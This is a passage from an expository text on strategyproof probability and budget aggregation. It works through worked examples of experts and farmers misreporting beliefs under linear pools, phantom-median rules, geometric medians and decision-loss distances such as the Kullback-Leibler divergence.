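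Under L1 preferences with two projects, every strategyproof rule that treats members alike, treats projects alike and responds continuously to the reports is a moving-phantom rule. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) shows that other rules also have these properties when there are three or more projects. One of them starts from a moving-phantom rule called GreedyMax, which gives each project the highest share that any member proposed, up to a common cap that makes the total 1. The new rule then cuts any project above a chosen threshold of at least one half back to that threshold and divides the excess equally among the others. This rule is strategyproof, but it overrides unanimous opinions. With a threshold of one half, a council whose members all wanted to spend everything on parks would spend only half on parks and a quarter on each of the other two projects.

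With m projects, any strategyproof rule with the same properties must sometimes return a result at an L1 distance of at least (m − 1)/m from the average. For three projects this bound is two thirds, and a moving-phantom rule by Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin already guarantees that the distance never exceeds it. De Berg and colleagues had hoped that such rules might stay closer to the average, which they treat as the benchmark of fairness because it amounts to letting each member spend an equal part of the budget.

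### When the outcomes have an order

Parks, roads and schools have no natural order, so it makes sense for a budget rule to treat them alike. Laraki and Varloot object to using the L1 distance for outcomes that do have an order, such as levels of an eruption. As in the earthquake example, the L1 distance ignores that order. On a scale of m levels, the L1 distance between certainty of the lowest level and certainty of any other level is always 2. If we instead add up the gaps in cumulative probability, the distance from the lowest level is 1 to the next level and m − 1 to the highest.

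Whatever the exponent r, the L_r distance between two probability vectors stays the same when the outcomes are reordered in the same way in both vectors. So an expert who thinks that the highest level is the worst mistake the group could make can't express that with such a distance.

The choice of distance also affects which lies count as successful. Suppose the three rows of the council's table are forecasts of a low, medium or high eruption, and the authorities use Independent Markets to combine them. Expert 1 believes (0.7, 0.3, 0) and again reports (0.9, 0.1, 0).

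| | Low | Medium | High | At most low | At most medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's belief | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Group if she is honest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Group after the lie | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Her L1 distance is 0.8 whether or not she lies. But the lie moves the group's probability of "at most low" toward her own and leaves "at most medium" unchanged, so her total gap in cumulative probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If the authorities reopen a village when the probability of a low eruption reaches 0.45, the lie gets the village reopened, as she would have chosen on her own forecast. Independent Markets is strategyproof for L1 preferences, but that doesn't prevent her from changing this decision by lying.

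### No rule resists both kinds of lie

Laraki and Varloot prove that a rule usually cannot be safe from manipulation under both distances. If there are at least four outcomes, only dictatorial rules are level-strategyproof, strategyproof for L1 preferences, and certainty-preserving. Certainty-preserving means that the group rules out every event that all the experts rule out.

Their proof begins with two experts and constructs a lie. The proportional rule, which with two experts has one phantom fixed at 0.5 for every threshold, shows how it works:

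| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expert 2's belief | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Group if both are honest | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expert 2's false report | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group after the lie | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Expert 2's lie halves the L1 distance between the group's distribution and her beliefs, from 0.4 to 0.2, but increases the total gap in cumulative probability from 0.2 to 0.3. When both experts were honest, the group's probability of "at most level 2" was 0.6, the same as hers. Her lie shifts 0.1 from level 2 to level 3. This brings the group's probabilities for those two levels to the values she believes, but it also lowers the probability of "at most level 2" to 0.5, which she believes is less accurate.

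A certainty-preserving rule has constant phantoms. With two experts, the phantoms that matter are those for expert 1 alone and expert 2 alone. A lie of this kind works unless one of these phantoms is at 1 and the other is at 0, in which case the expert whose phantom is at 1 is a dictator. Laraki and Varloot extend the result to larger groups by adding experts one at a time. When the new expert's report duplicates someone else's, the rule works like one for the smaller group, which must already have a dictator.

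With three outcomes, every level-strategyproof rule is also strategyproof for L1 preferences. Each of the two thresholds separates the middle outcome from one of the ends, so moving a threshold changes the middle probability and one end probability by the same amount. Under a level-strategyproof rule, a lie can't bring an end probability closer to the liar's own, so if the middle probability gets closer, the end probabilities move away by at least as much in total. When the third volcanologist lied to reduce the probability of a medium eruption from 0.333 to 0.217, her L1 distance stayed at 0.733. With four outcomes, the middle threshold separates two inner outcomes, so moving it can bring both of their probabilities closer to the liar's own.

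The reverse implication fails even with three outcomes, as expert 1's lie under Independent Markets shows.

The other exception is rules that don't preserve certainty. With four outcomes, infinitely many of them satisfy both kinds of strategyproofness. Laraki and Varloot's construction takes the lowest reported probability of "at most level 1" and the highest of "at most level 3". Suppose that for "at most level 2" it takes the median of two experts' reports and a phantom report of 0.5. If one expert is certain of level 1 and the other of level 4, the group gives a probability of 0.5 each to levels 2 and 3, which both experts consider impossible, and zero to levels 1 and 4.

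### Measuring ratios

Both distances so far measure differences in probability. On either of them, a change from 1% to 0.1% is tiny, although it makes the outcome ten times less likely. The Aitchison distance compares ratios instead. For m outcomes that all have positive probability, its square is

d(p, q)² = (1/m) Σ (log(pᵢ/pⱼ) − log(qᵢ/qⱼ))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. Suppose an expert gives no flood, a minor flood and a major flood the probabilities (0.9, 0.09, 0.01). The table compares two possible group opinions with hers.

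| Group's opinion | L1 distance | Total cumulative gap | Aitchison distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) | 0.018 | 0.009 | 1.92 |
| (0.8, 0.18, 0.02) | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

The first opinion is much closer to hers under the first two distances. The second is closer under the Aitchison distance, because the first gives a major flood a tenth of the probability she does. A lie that moved the group from the second opinion to the first would therefore succeed under the first two distances, but under the Aitchison distance it would move the group further from her opinion.

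Feys used this distance in his impossibility result about rules that combine opinions into a weighted geometric average. He was studying automated market makers, programs that trade crypto assets at prices set by a formula. Liquidity providers, who deposit the assets, bear the formula's risk but have no vote on it. In the formulas he considers, each asset has a positive weight and the weights add up to 1, so a provider's preferred weights have the same form as a probability function.

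He chose the Aitchison distance because the price of one asset in terms of another depends on the ratio of their weights. Two sets of weights can be close in ordinary distance and still imply very different prices for an asset with a small weight. He also derives the distance from the assumption that a provider's loss is the sum of the squared errors in all the log price ratios, which is proportional to the square of the Aitchison distance.

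Feys imposes these conditions on the rule:

- it accepts every combination of preferred weights and isn't constant;
- no other set of weights would be better for every provider;
- it treats providers alike, apart from differences in their deposits;
- it responds continuously to the reports and deposits;
- the ratio between two assets' weights depends only on the providers' own ratios for those two assets, and on their deposits.

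With three or more assets, the result follows mainly from the last condition. For every combination of reports, the rule must produce ratios that are consistent with each other, so that the ratio of asset 1 to asset 2, multiplied by the ratio of asset 2 to asset 3, equals the ratio of asset 1 to asset 3. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the argument is then much like the one that leads from propositionwise independence to linear pools. The rule must take a weighted average of the log ratios, which is the same as taking a weighted geometric average of the reports.

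Averages of this kind can be manipulated unless one provider has all the weight. When the deposits are equal, equal treatment requires equal weights, so no strategyproof rule meets all the conditions. In Feys's example, one of two providers with equal deposits prefers (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the other prefers (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). If both are honest, the rule returns about (0.268, 0.464, 0.268). If the second provider instead reports (1/11, 9/11, 1/11), the rule returns her preferred (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

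A result that matches her opinion exactly is at distance 0 on any measure, so the verdict on geometric averages doesn't depend on using the Aitchison distance. The choice of distance does affect which rules satisfy the condition that no other weights are better for everybody.

With only two assets there is only one ratio, so the last condition holds automatically. A median of the log ratios with suitable phantoms then meets the other conditions and is strategyproof. With more assets, one option Feys lists is to give up the last condition. He defends the condition by arguing that it lets a provider check the price of two assets against opinions about those two alone, but he accepts that some providers might prefer a rule that considers all the assets together.

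### Reasons for preferring one distance

A modeller can justify each distance without mentioning a decision. The L1 distance between two opinions is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it is a natural choice for someone who thinks that equal disagreements matter equally, whichever event they concern.

The cumulative distance is a natural choice when the outcomes have an order. But the order alone doesn't determine how much worse it is to confuse a low eruption with a high one than with a medium one. Adding up the gaps with equal weights assumes that every step on the scale matters equally.

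An advantage of the Aitchison distance is that it stays the same when two people update on the same evidence by Bayes' rule, provided they agree on how likely that evidence is in each state. Their L1 distance can change a great deal. Suppose one expert gives a flood a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.1%, and both then see evidence that is 99 times as likely if a flood is coming as if it isn't. Their probabilities rise to 50% and about 9%, and their L1 distance rises from 0.018 to about 0.82. But the Aitchison distance isn't defined for anyone who gives an outcome a probability of 0, so it can't be used for experts who are certain.

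These are good reasons for using a distance to measure disagreement, but they don't show that the distance describes what the influencer wants, which strategyproofness also requires. An expert might agree that the L1 distance is the best measure of how far apart two opinions are and still lie because she cares most about the probability of a major flood.

One response is to look for rules that work under many distances, so that the modeller doesn't have to know which one the influencer uses. Level-strategyproofness partly achieves this because it covers every weighting of the thresholds and every exponent. The theorem about four outcomes limits this approach, since a certainty-preserving rule without a dictator can't also cover L1 preferences.

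The other response is to derive the distance from what the influencer stands to lose, as Feys does with price ratios. Even then, the squared loss is only an approximation, because a provider's actual profit also depends on fees and on the sequence of trades. Feys leaves open whether any distance between weights could represent that profit.

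## Manipulating the belief behind a shared investment

A modeller can start from a decision instead of choosing a distance and hoping it matches what the influencer wants. Chambers and colleagues specify what a group will do with its pooled belief, give the members preferences over the results, and work out which reports would benefit each member. They do this because they think a measure of closeness imposed by the modeller can't predict who will lie. Dietrich and List, by contrast, were looking for opportunities to lie rather than incentives to do so.

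These positions are compatible because they address different questions. An expert panel's probabilities may inform many decisions that nobody can list in advance, so a designer may reasonably want to remove opportunities for manipulation without guessing who will use them. But if the question is how people will behave, the objection needs an answer. Its force depends on the number of possible states. With two states, almost any measure of closeness predicts correctly in the investment problem, but with three the prediction can be wrong.

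### The shared field

Suppose Ines and Tom own a field together. They can plant rice, which grows only in a wet year, or millet, which grows only in a dry one. They share the harvest and are equally averse to risk, so they disagree only about the weather. A planner asks each of them for the probability of a wet year, averages the two reports, and chooses the best split of the field between rice and millet given that average.

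This is a simple case of what Chambers and colleagues call a public portfolio choice problem. A group divides a fixed amount of wealth among assets, each of which pays out in only one state. The paper treats this as an abstract version of choosing an environmental or health policy under uncertainty. The group members' disagreement isn't just due to different information, so learning what the others think doesn't change anyone's mind. The members know each other's beliefs, but the planner doesn't.

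The assumption of common tastes excludes people like the hotel owner. Chambers and colleagues justify the assumption partly with Mongin's 1995 theorem that, when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, only a dictatorship can respect every unanimous preference between uncertain prospects and still choose by expected utility.

In the evacuation example, the agency changed its decision only when its probability crossed a threshold. Here, each belief leads to a different division of the field, so any change in the pooled belief matters to somebody.

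### Two people who exaggerate

Let the utility of a harvest be its natural logarithm. If rice gets a share x of the field, someone who gives a wet year the probability q expects a utility of

q ln x + (1 − q) ln(1 − x).

This is highest when x = q, so the planner plants rice on a share of the field equal to the pooled probability.

Ines believes the probability of a wet year is 0.6, and Tom believes it is 0.8. If both report honestly, rice gets 0.7 of the field, which is too much for Ines and too little for Tom. The table shows what happens if they take turns adjusting their reports.

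| | Ines's report | Tom's report | Pooled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ines adjusts | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tom adjusts | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Ines adjusts | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

On his turn, Tom would need to report 1.2 to bring the pool to 0.8, so he reports 1, the highest he can. Ines then lowers her report to 0.2, and Tom can't raise his any further. The reports 0.2 and 1 are a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither of them can gain by changing only their own report. It is the only equilibrium with these beliefs.

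Compared with honest reporting, Ines gains about 0.023 in expected utility, judged by her own belief, and Tom loses about 0.066, judged by his. For log utility, her gain equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the honest pool from her belief. She gets exactly the field she wants because her belief is nearer to one half. Reports must lie between 0 and 1, so either of them can keep the pool at or below one half by reporting 0, or at or above one half by reporting 1. Tom can't push the pool above 0.6 while Ines can still lower her report.

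If both beliefs are below 0.5, the equilibrium belief is the higher one, for the same reason. If Ines believed 0.4 and Tom 0.8, she would report 0, he would report 1, and the pool would be 0.5, which neither believes. In every case, the equilibrium belief is the median of Ines's belief, Tom's belief and 0.5.

Anyone who saw only the reports 0.2 and 1 would conclude that Ines and Tom disagree deeply, though their beliefs are only 0.2 apart. Chambers and colleagues suggest that such exaggeration is common in environmental and health issues and makes opinion look more polarised than it is. They present a model but no data, so this is a conjecture.

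A closeness-based account would have predicted the same reports. Ines's preference over the pooled belief is single-peaked at 0.6, so her best report brings the pool to 0.6 or as near to it as possible. Somebody who wanted only to reduce the difference between the pool and 0.6 would make the same report, and so would a farmer who was more averse to risk than Ines, or less. To predict her report, the modeller needs to know only that she wants the group to share her belief, which follows from the common tastes.

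### Reports as bets

With many people and many states, it is less clear what exaggerating means. Chambers and colleagues address this with a comparison to parimutuel betting, the system used at racetracks. All the bets go into one pool, and those who backed the winning horse share it in proportion to their bets. The price of a horse is the share of the pool bet on it. In 1959, Eisenberg and Gale proposed using such prices to combine beliefs.

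In the version that Chambers and colleagues use, each of the n bettors has 1/n to spend and wants the highest expected winnings. A bettor therefore bets on the states for which her own probability is highest relative to the price. The market is in equilibrium when every bettor does this and each state's price equals the share of the money bet on it.

The paper proves that this market and the investment game have the same equilibria when utility is logarithmic and the planner uses an equally weighted linear pool. Each person's report corresponds to how she would divide her money among the states, and the pooled belief corresponds to the prices.

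For Ines and Tom, the prices are 0.6 for a wet year and 0.4 for a dry one, and each has 0.5 to spend. Tom thinks a wet year is worth 0.8, so he bets everything on it, which corresponds to a report of 1. Ines thinks both prices are right, so she doesn't mind how she divides her money. For the prices to hold, she has to put 0.1 on a wet year and 0.4 on a dry one. That puts a fifth of her money on a wet year, which corresponds to her report of 0.2.

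The match comes from the logarithm. A small increase in the field's rice share raises expected utility at a rate of p/x, where p is the probability of a wet year and x is the share already planted with rice. In the investment game, x equals the pooled probability. Ines therefore shifts her report toward the states where the ratio of her probability to the pooled one is highest, and a bettor who isn't averse to risk compares the same ratios. Exaggerating in this game means putting all one's weight on the states one thinks the group underestimates most.

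### The same median from two directions

For two states and n people, Chambers and colleagues show that the equilibrium belief is

median(p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n).

The values from 1/n to (n − 1)/n are phantom voters in Moulin's sense, and they come from people exaggerating as far as they can. If m people report 1 and the rest report 0, the pool is m/n, and nobody wants to change their report if the m people all believe at least m/n and the others at most m/n. Three farmers who believe 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 report 0, 0 and 1, so the pool is one third, while their honest average would have been 0.4. Otherwise, the median is one person's belief. Everybody with a higher belief reports 1, everybody with a lower belief reports 0, and she chooses the report that brings the pool to her own belief. The original flood experts, who believed 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, would report 0, 0.2 and 1, for a pool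 of 0.4.

Laraki and Varloot's proportional rule uses the same formula at every threshold. The planner can therefore either use a linear pool and let people exaggerate, or ask for honest reports and take this median. For two states, both methods give the same pooled belief. The median is easier for participants because they can report honestly without knowing what anyone else believes, whereas under the linear pool Ines has to know Tom's report to choose hers.

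The result is also Pareto-efficient when there are two states, whatever attitude to risk the agents share, because it always lies between the lowest and highest beliefs. Moving the pool in either direction would make somebody worse off.

### When everybody loses by exaggerating

Now suppose a normal year is also possible, and maize grows only in a normal year. Ines rules out a dry year and Tom rules out a wet one, as in a three-state example from Chambers and colleagues. Utility is still logarithmic.

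| | Wet | Normal | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's belief | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tom's belief | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pool if both are honest | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ines's equilibrium report | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Tom's equilibrium report | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Pool in equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both would prefer the honest average. By their own beliefs, each expects a utility of about −1.04 from it and about −1.10 from the equilibrium. They agree that a normal year has a probability of one half, but each relies on the other to support maize and puts the spare weight on the crop that the other doesn't want, so the field ends up with less maize than either thinks it should have.

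Neither Tom nor Ines can fix this alone. If Tom reported honestly, Ines's best reply would be to report (3/4, 1/4, 0), which would make the pool (3/8, 3/8, 1/4) and raise her expected utility to about −0.98.

The objection to outside measures is strong in this case. Ines's L1 distance from the pool is one half when both are honest and stays one half after she lies. No other report would make it smaller, so a modeller who assumed L1 preferences would conclude that she has no reason to lie. To predict the lie, the modeller would have to choose a distance that reflects the investment.

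Dietrich and List's definition does count the lie as manipulation, because it moves the probability of a wet year from 1/4 toward her belief of 1/2. It also counts a report of (1, 0, 0), which would bring that probability exactly to her belief. But this report would reduce the probability of a normal year to 1/4, and her expected utility would be the same as if she had been honest. The definition covers opportunities to manipulate, as Dietrich and List intended, but doesn't distinguish a lie that raises her expected utility from one that leaves it unchanged.

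With three states, the equilibrium no longer matches the proportional rule. Ordered from wet to dry, Ines's cumulative probabilities are 1/2 and 1, and Tom's are 0 and 1/2. With two people, the rule has one phantom, at 1/2, so the median is 1/2 at both thresholds and the result is (1/2, 0, 1/2). The planner would plant no maize, although both farmers give a normal year probability 1/2. With log utility, both would have an expected utility of minus infinity, because they would have no harvest in a normal year. The rule is level-strategyproof, but that does not help them here, because their problem depends on the probability of the middle outcome.

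### Designing a game

A planner who knows that people will exaggerate could look for a game whose equilibrium gives a good result, and the messages people send in that game needn't be beliefs. An aggregation rule is Nash-implementable if there is some game in which every Nash equilibrium leads to the belief the rule would have chosen from the members' true beliefs. This is less demanding than strategyproofness because members can lie as long as the result is right, but they have to know each other's beliefs.

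Chambers and colleagues adapt a condition called monotonicity from Eric Maskin's work on implementation. Suppose a game has an equilibrium in which the group ends up with belief q, so no member can get a result she prefers by changing her message. Now suppose the members' true beliefs change, but no member ranks any result above q that she didn't rank above it before. The old messages are still an equilibrium, so the rule must still choose q. No game can implement a rule that would choose something else.

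Checking monotonicity directly requires knowing everybody's preferences. The paper's main result replaces it with a condition called recursive invariance, which mentions only beliefs:

f((1 − λ₁)p₁ + λ₁f(p), …, (1 − λₙ)pₙ + λₙf(p)) = f(p).

Here f(p) is the group's belief when the members believe p₁ to pₙ, and each λ is any number from 0 to 1. If every member's belief moves in a straight line some part of the way toward the group's, the group's belief must stay the same.

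The linear pool fails this condition. Ines and Tom's honest average is 0.7, but if Tom's belief moved from 0.8 to 0.7, the average would fall to 0.65, so no game can guarantee the honest average. The median of their two beliefs and 0.5 satisfies the condition, because moving a belief toward the median without crossing it leaves the median unchanged.

### Why the attitude to risk drops out

The equivalence holds for any smooth, risk-averse utility function that meets some technical conditions, as long as all the members share it. Suppose the group believes q and has planted the field in the way that is best for anyone who believes q. If Ines's new belief lies between her old one and q, her expected utility from any planting is a weighted average of what she would have expected with her old belief and what someone who believes q would expect. If a different planting would be no better under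 either of those beliefs, it is no better under her new one, so moving toward q never gives her a new reason to object.

A move in any other direction gives her a new reason to object. Chambers and colleagues prove that some small change in the planting would be an improvement by her new belief but not by her old one. How much the members dislike risk affects the size of her gain, but not which moves give her a new reason to object.

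Recursive invariance resembles the reinforcement monotonicity that Dietrich and List derived without any preferences. It allows more rules because it applies to the whole belief at once, whereas their condition applies to each proposition separately.

### The geometric median

One of these rules is the geometric median, the belief with the smallest total straight-line distance from the members' beliefs. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If three farmers are each certain of a different kind of year, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), whereas taking the median of each probability separately would give (0, 0, 0).

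The geometric median satisfies recursive invariance because it depends only on the direction of each member's belief from it, not on the distance. It is as if every member pulls the group toward her own belief with the same force, however far away she is, and the forces cancel out at the geometric median. If the farmer who is certain of a wet year moves halfway toward the group, to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), she still pulls in the same direction, so the forces still balance. The average would instead move to about (0.22, 0.39, 0.39). An average minimises the sum of the squared distances, so each member's pull grows with her distance, and the farmer weakens hers by moving closer. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* notes the same contrast for a single number, where minimising the sum of the distances gives the median and minimising the sum of their squares gives the average.

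A rule built on a distance can pass a test derived from a decision because the distance is part of the procedure for combining beliefs, and nobody has to assume that Ines cares about it. Chambers and colleagues credit earlier work by Brady and Chambers, who showed that recursive invariance is equivalent to monotonicity when people only want the result to be near their own ideal point in straight-line distance. The same rules pass Maskin's test under both accounts, although the accounts differ on which lies benefit Ines.

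A rule must pass this test to be Nash-implementable. With at least three members, passing is also sufficient if the rule satisfies No Veto Power, which means that when all members but one share a belief, the group adopts it. The geometric median satisfies this condition. The paper proves sufficiency by constructing a game in which each member states what every member believes and names a whole number. If they all give the same account, the planner applies the rule to it. If one member gives a different account, the planner follows hers only when, according to the others' account of her beliefs, she wouldn't prefer the result. She can therefore gain by dissenting only if the others have misdescribed her. If more than one dissents, the planner uses the numbers to choose whose account to follow. The game shows that implementation is possible, but it would be a strange procedure for a real committee.

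Parimutuel prices don't satisfy No Veto Power. If two of three farmers believe 0.1 and the third believes 0.3, the price is 0.3, because the third can report 0.9 while the others can't report less than 0. The prices are still implementable, since the linear pool is a game that produces them when utility is logarithmic. No Veto Power is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the paper gives a weaker condition, adapted from Moore and Repullo, that is both sufficient and necessary.

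### Whether honesty can always be best

Every strategyproof rule satisfies recursive invariance, but the converse is false. For example, suppose Tom is certain of a normal year, a third farmer, Rosa, is certain of a dry one, and Ines believes (0.6, 0.4, 0). The planner uses the geometric median.

| | Wet | Normal | Dry | Ines's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group if all are honest | 0.306 | 0.510 | 0.184 | −0.979 |
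| Group if Ines reports (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | −0.976 |

Ines gains a little from the lie because the planner gives less land to millet, which she is sure will fail. But the lie increases the straight-line distance between the group's belief and hers from about 0.364 to 0.385, and it increases the L1 distance too. She therefore has a reason to tell a lie that backfires by either measure of distance.

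With two states, medians with phantoms are strategyproof for the investment problem. With three or more, dictatorial rules and constant rules, which ignore the reports, are strategyproof, but Chambers and colleagues leave open whether any other reasonable rule is.

A 1991 theorem by Zhou suggests that the answer may be no. It concerns groups that choose a single point, such as a mix of public goods, from a convex set. Every non-dictatorial strategyproof rule for such choices produces only results that lie on a line, whereas beliefs about three states fill a two-dimensional triangle. But Zhou's proof assumes that people can have any convex preferences, or at least any quadratic ones. In the investment problem, everybody has the same utility function, so a person's belief determines her entire ranking of the possible results. A rule therefore has to be strategyproof for far fewer preferences,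 and one that fails for Zhou's larger class might work here.

### When tastes differ too

In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) let people differ in both their beliefs and their tastes. Group members report how likely they think each state is and how much they value each outcome, and a rule uses these reports to choose a plan that specifies an outcome for every state. The group never forms a collective belief, so a definition by distance has nothing to measure, but people can still gain by misreporting their beliefs.

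In their example, a city council has to choose a site for an airport. Since the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out a good voting method, the mayor proposes that a race between two horses decide who chooses the site. Ann chooses if horse 1 wins, and Bob chooses if horse 2 wins. Neither has a reason to lie about their favourite site, since each person's choice takes effect only if their horse wins.

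The council can also use their beliefs. Suppose Ann starts with horse 1 and Bob with horse 2, and they swap whenever each thinks the other's horse is more likely to win. If Ann gives horse 1 a probability of 0.3 and Bob gives it 0.6, they swap. Ann's chance of choosing the site then rises from 0.3 to 0.7 by her estimate, and Bob's rises from 0.4 to 0.6 by his. Neither can gain by lying about which horse is more likely to win, because a lie could only leave them with the horse they consider less likely. Another strategyproof method is to let Ann pick the horse she thinks more likely to win and give Bob the other.

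Bahel and Sprumont prove that with at least three outcomes, every rule that is strategyproof and respects unanimous choices divides the states into groups fixed by the designer. Within each group, control of the states is fixed, depends on one member's choice from a menu, or depends on whether two members agree to swap.

Chambers and colleagues summarise this result as a state-by-state dictatorship. The outcome in each state is indeed always some member's favourite, but the summary omits that which member it is can depend on the beliefs people report, and that at most two members' preferences affect the outcome in any given state.

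The limit of two is necessary because a third person gives the others more to gain by lying. Suppose Ann, Bob and a third councillor, Chuck, divide three states under a rule that uses the beliefs Ann reports to decide who gets which. Ann gives the states probabilities of 0.52, 0.12 and 0.36. She values Bob's favourite site as much as her own, at 1, and Chuck's at 0. If she is honest, the rule gives her state 1, Bob state 2 and Chuck state 3, and her expected utility is 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.64. If she claims that state 3 is the most likely, the rule gives her state 3, Bob state 1 and Chuck state 2. Her expected utility rises to 0.52 + 0.36 = 0.88 because Chuck now gets a state she thinks is less likely.

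These rules never select a compromise. If Ann values three sites at 1, 0.99 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.99 and 1, the middle site is nearly ideal for both, but no strategyproof rule that respects unanimous choices selects it. If the council also requires Pareto efficiency, judged by the members' beliefs before they know the state, only dictatorial rules remain.

The rules also don't apply to Ines and Tom's field. Bahel and Sprumont assume that the group can choose the outcome in each state separately, and they give home insurance as a case where it can't. A couple can buy insurance or save the premium, but they can't save the premium if there is no fire and still be covered if there is one. Similarly, the farmers can't have more rice in a wet year without having less of something else in another year. The theorem therefore doesn't answer the open question about investments.

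Even for airports, people may not see that honesty is their best strategy. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which the worst result of being honest must be at least as good as the best result of lying. Suppose Ann names her site for horse 1 before Bob names his for horse 2. If she is honest, Bob might still choose the site she likes least. If she lies and names her second choice, Bob might happen to choose her favourite. The lie didn't influence him, but Ann has to reason through his possible choices one at a time to see that. Panda and Pramanik prove that only the dictatorial rules among those Bahel and Sprumont found meet the stricter standard.

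## The distance that a decision problem implies

When Ines's false report moved the pooled belief from 0.7 to her own 0.6, her gain in expected utility equalled the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two beliefs differ. That measure followed from the decision about the field and from her logarithmic utility. Every decision problem produces a measure of this kind, so a modeller who knows the decision can calculate how much a wrong belief matters instead of picking a distance.

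Let a_p be the action with the highest expected utility under belief p, and let E_p stand for an expectation taken under p. The decision loss is

d(p, q) = E_p[u(a_p)] − E_p[u(a_q)].

The distance d(p, q) is the expected utility, calculated under belief p, that someone loses by acting on belief q instead of p. It is never negative, because no action has higher expected utility under p than a_p. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, use the same formula for the value of news that changes a decision-maker's belief from q to p. If utility is measured in money, d(p, q) is the most she could have paid for the news without regretting it afterwards.

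If an influencer believes p and her lie moves the group's belief from q to q′, she gains d(p, q) − d(p, q′). This assumes she shares the group's aims, as Ines and Tom do. To calculate the hotel owner's gain, we would need her own utility function as well as the agency's.

### Logarithmic and squared losses

With logarithmic utility, each crop's share of the farmers' field equals the probability of its state. Judged by p, the best planting has an expected utility of Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the planting based on q has Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. The difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

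d(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

For Ines, this is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023. Frankel and Kamenica credit Kelly (1956) with the derivation from logarithmic utility.

Suppose an engineer has to announce the height of the next flood and loses the square of her error. Her best announcement is the mean height under her belief. Under p, the expected squared error of any announcement is the variance plus the squared difference between the announcement and p's mean. The variance is the same whatever she announces, so the decision loss is the squared difference between the two means. If the only question is whether a flood will happen, we can code a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. Each mean is then the probability of a flood, and the loss is (p − q)².

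With more than two states, very different beliefs can have the same mean. Someone certain of a two-metre flood would announce the same height as someone who thinks one metre and three metres equally likely, so the decision loss between them is 0. If the engineer had to announce a probability for each height and lost the sum of the squared errors in those probabilities, the decision loss would be the squared straight-line distance between the two beliefs, which is 1.5 here.

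### A decision with a threshold

Suppose a precaution costs t and averts a loss of 1. It is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above t. If p and q are on the same side of t, they lead to the same action and the decision loss is 0. If they are on opposite sides, the decision loss is |p − t|. For example, when p is above t and q is below it, the group acts on q and skips the precaution. Its expected loss under p is then p, instead of the t it would have paid for the precaution.

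The original evacuation decision is this problem with t = 0.5 and every amount doubled. The third expert believed 0.6, so the agency's average of 0.4 from the honest reports left her 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2 units worse off, which is the amount she gained by lying.

The table shows two lies by an influencer who believes 0.9, when t is 0.5.

| Group's belief if she is honest | Group's belief after the lie | Decision loss if she is honest | Decision loss after the lie |
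|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first lie moves the group's belief fifteen times as far as the second, but only the second changes the action. Both bring the group's belief closer to hers, so a closeness-based account counts both as manipulation and treats the first as the greater success.

The second lie looks much less serious when judged by the group's own honest belief. That belief was 0.49, so the group thought the precaution almost worth taking, and the expected loss from the mistake is only 0.01. A member whose belief is 0.1 would put the expected loss at 0.4.

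### When nobody knows the threshold

A panel's probability may inform many decisions with different thresholds. Suppose t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision loss is |p − t| for thresholds between p and q, and 0 for all others. Plotted against t, it forms a right-angled triangle whose base and height are both |p − q|, so the average loss is

(p − q)²/2.

Averaging reverses the comparison between the two lies. Moving the belief from 0.10 to 0.40 reduces the influencer's average loss from 0.32 to 0.125, while moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 reduces the loss only from about 0.084 to 0.076. A closeness-based measure can therefore summarise the decisions people expect to base on a belief, even though it is wrong for a particular one.

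Giving some thresholds more weight than others changes the average. Weighting each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. These weights are largest near 0 and 1, so they emphasise precautions worth taking even when the event is unlikely and precautions worth taking only when it is nearly certain. Their total is infinite, so they can't represent the probabilities of facing different thresholds. Frankel and Kamenica show that, with two states, every decision loss can be reproduced by some weighting of threshold decisions.

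The same calculation gives a decision-based reason to compare cumulative probabilities. Suppose a group must decide whether to take a separate precaution for each level event, and every threshold is equally likely. Its total average loss is then half the sum of the squared gaps in cumulative probability.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) uses this kind of averaging to explain how a person should value a belief before she knows what she will use it for. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 may later have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive or accept a bet. The right measure of error for her depends on which of these decisions she expects to face. The paper builds on a theorem from *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989), whose method of comparing forecasters includes all simple two-action decisions as special cases.

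### Proper scoring rules

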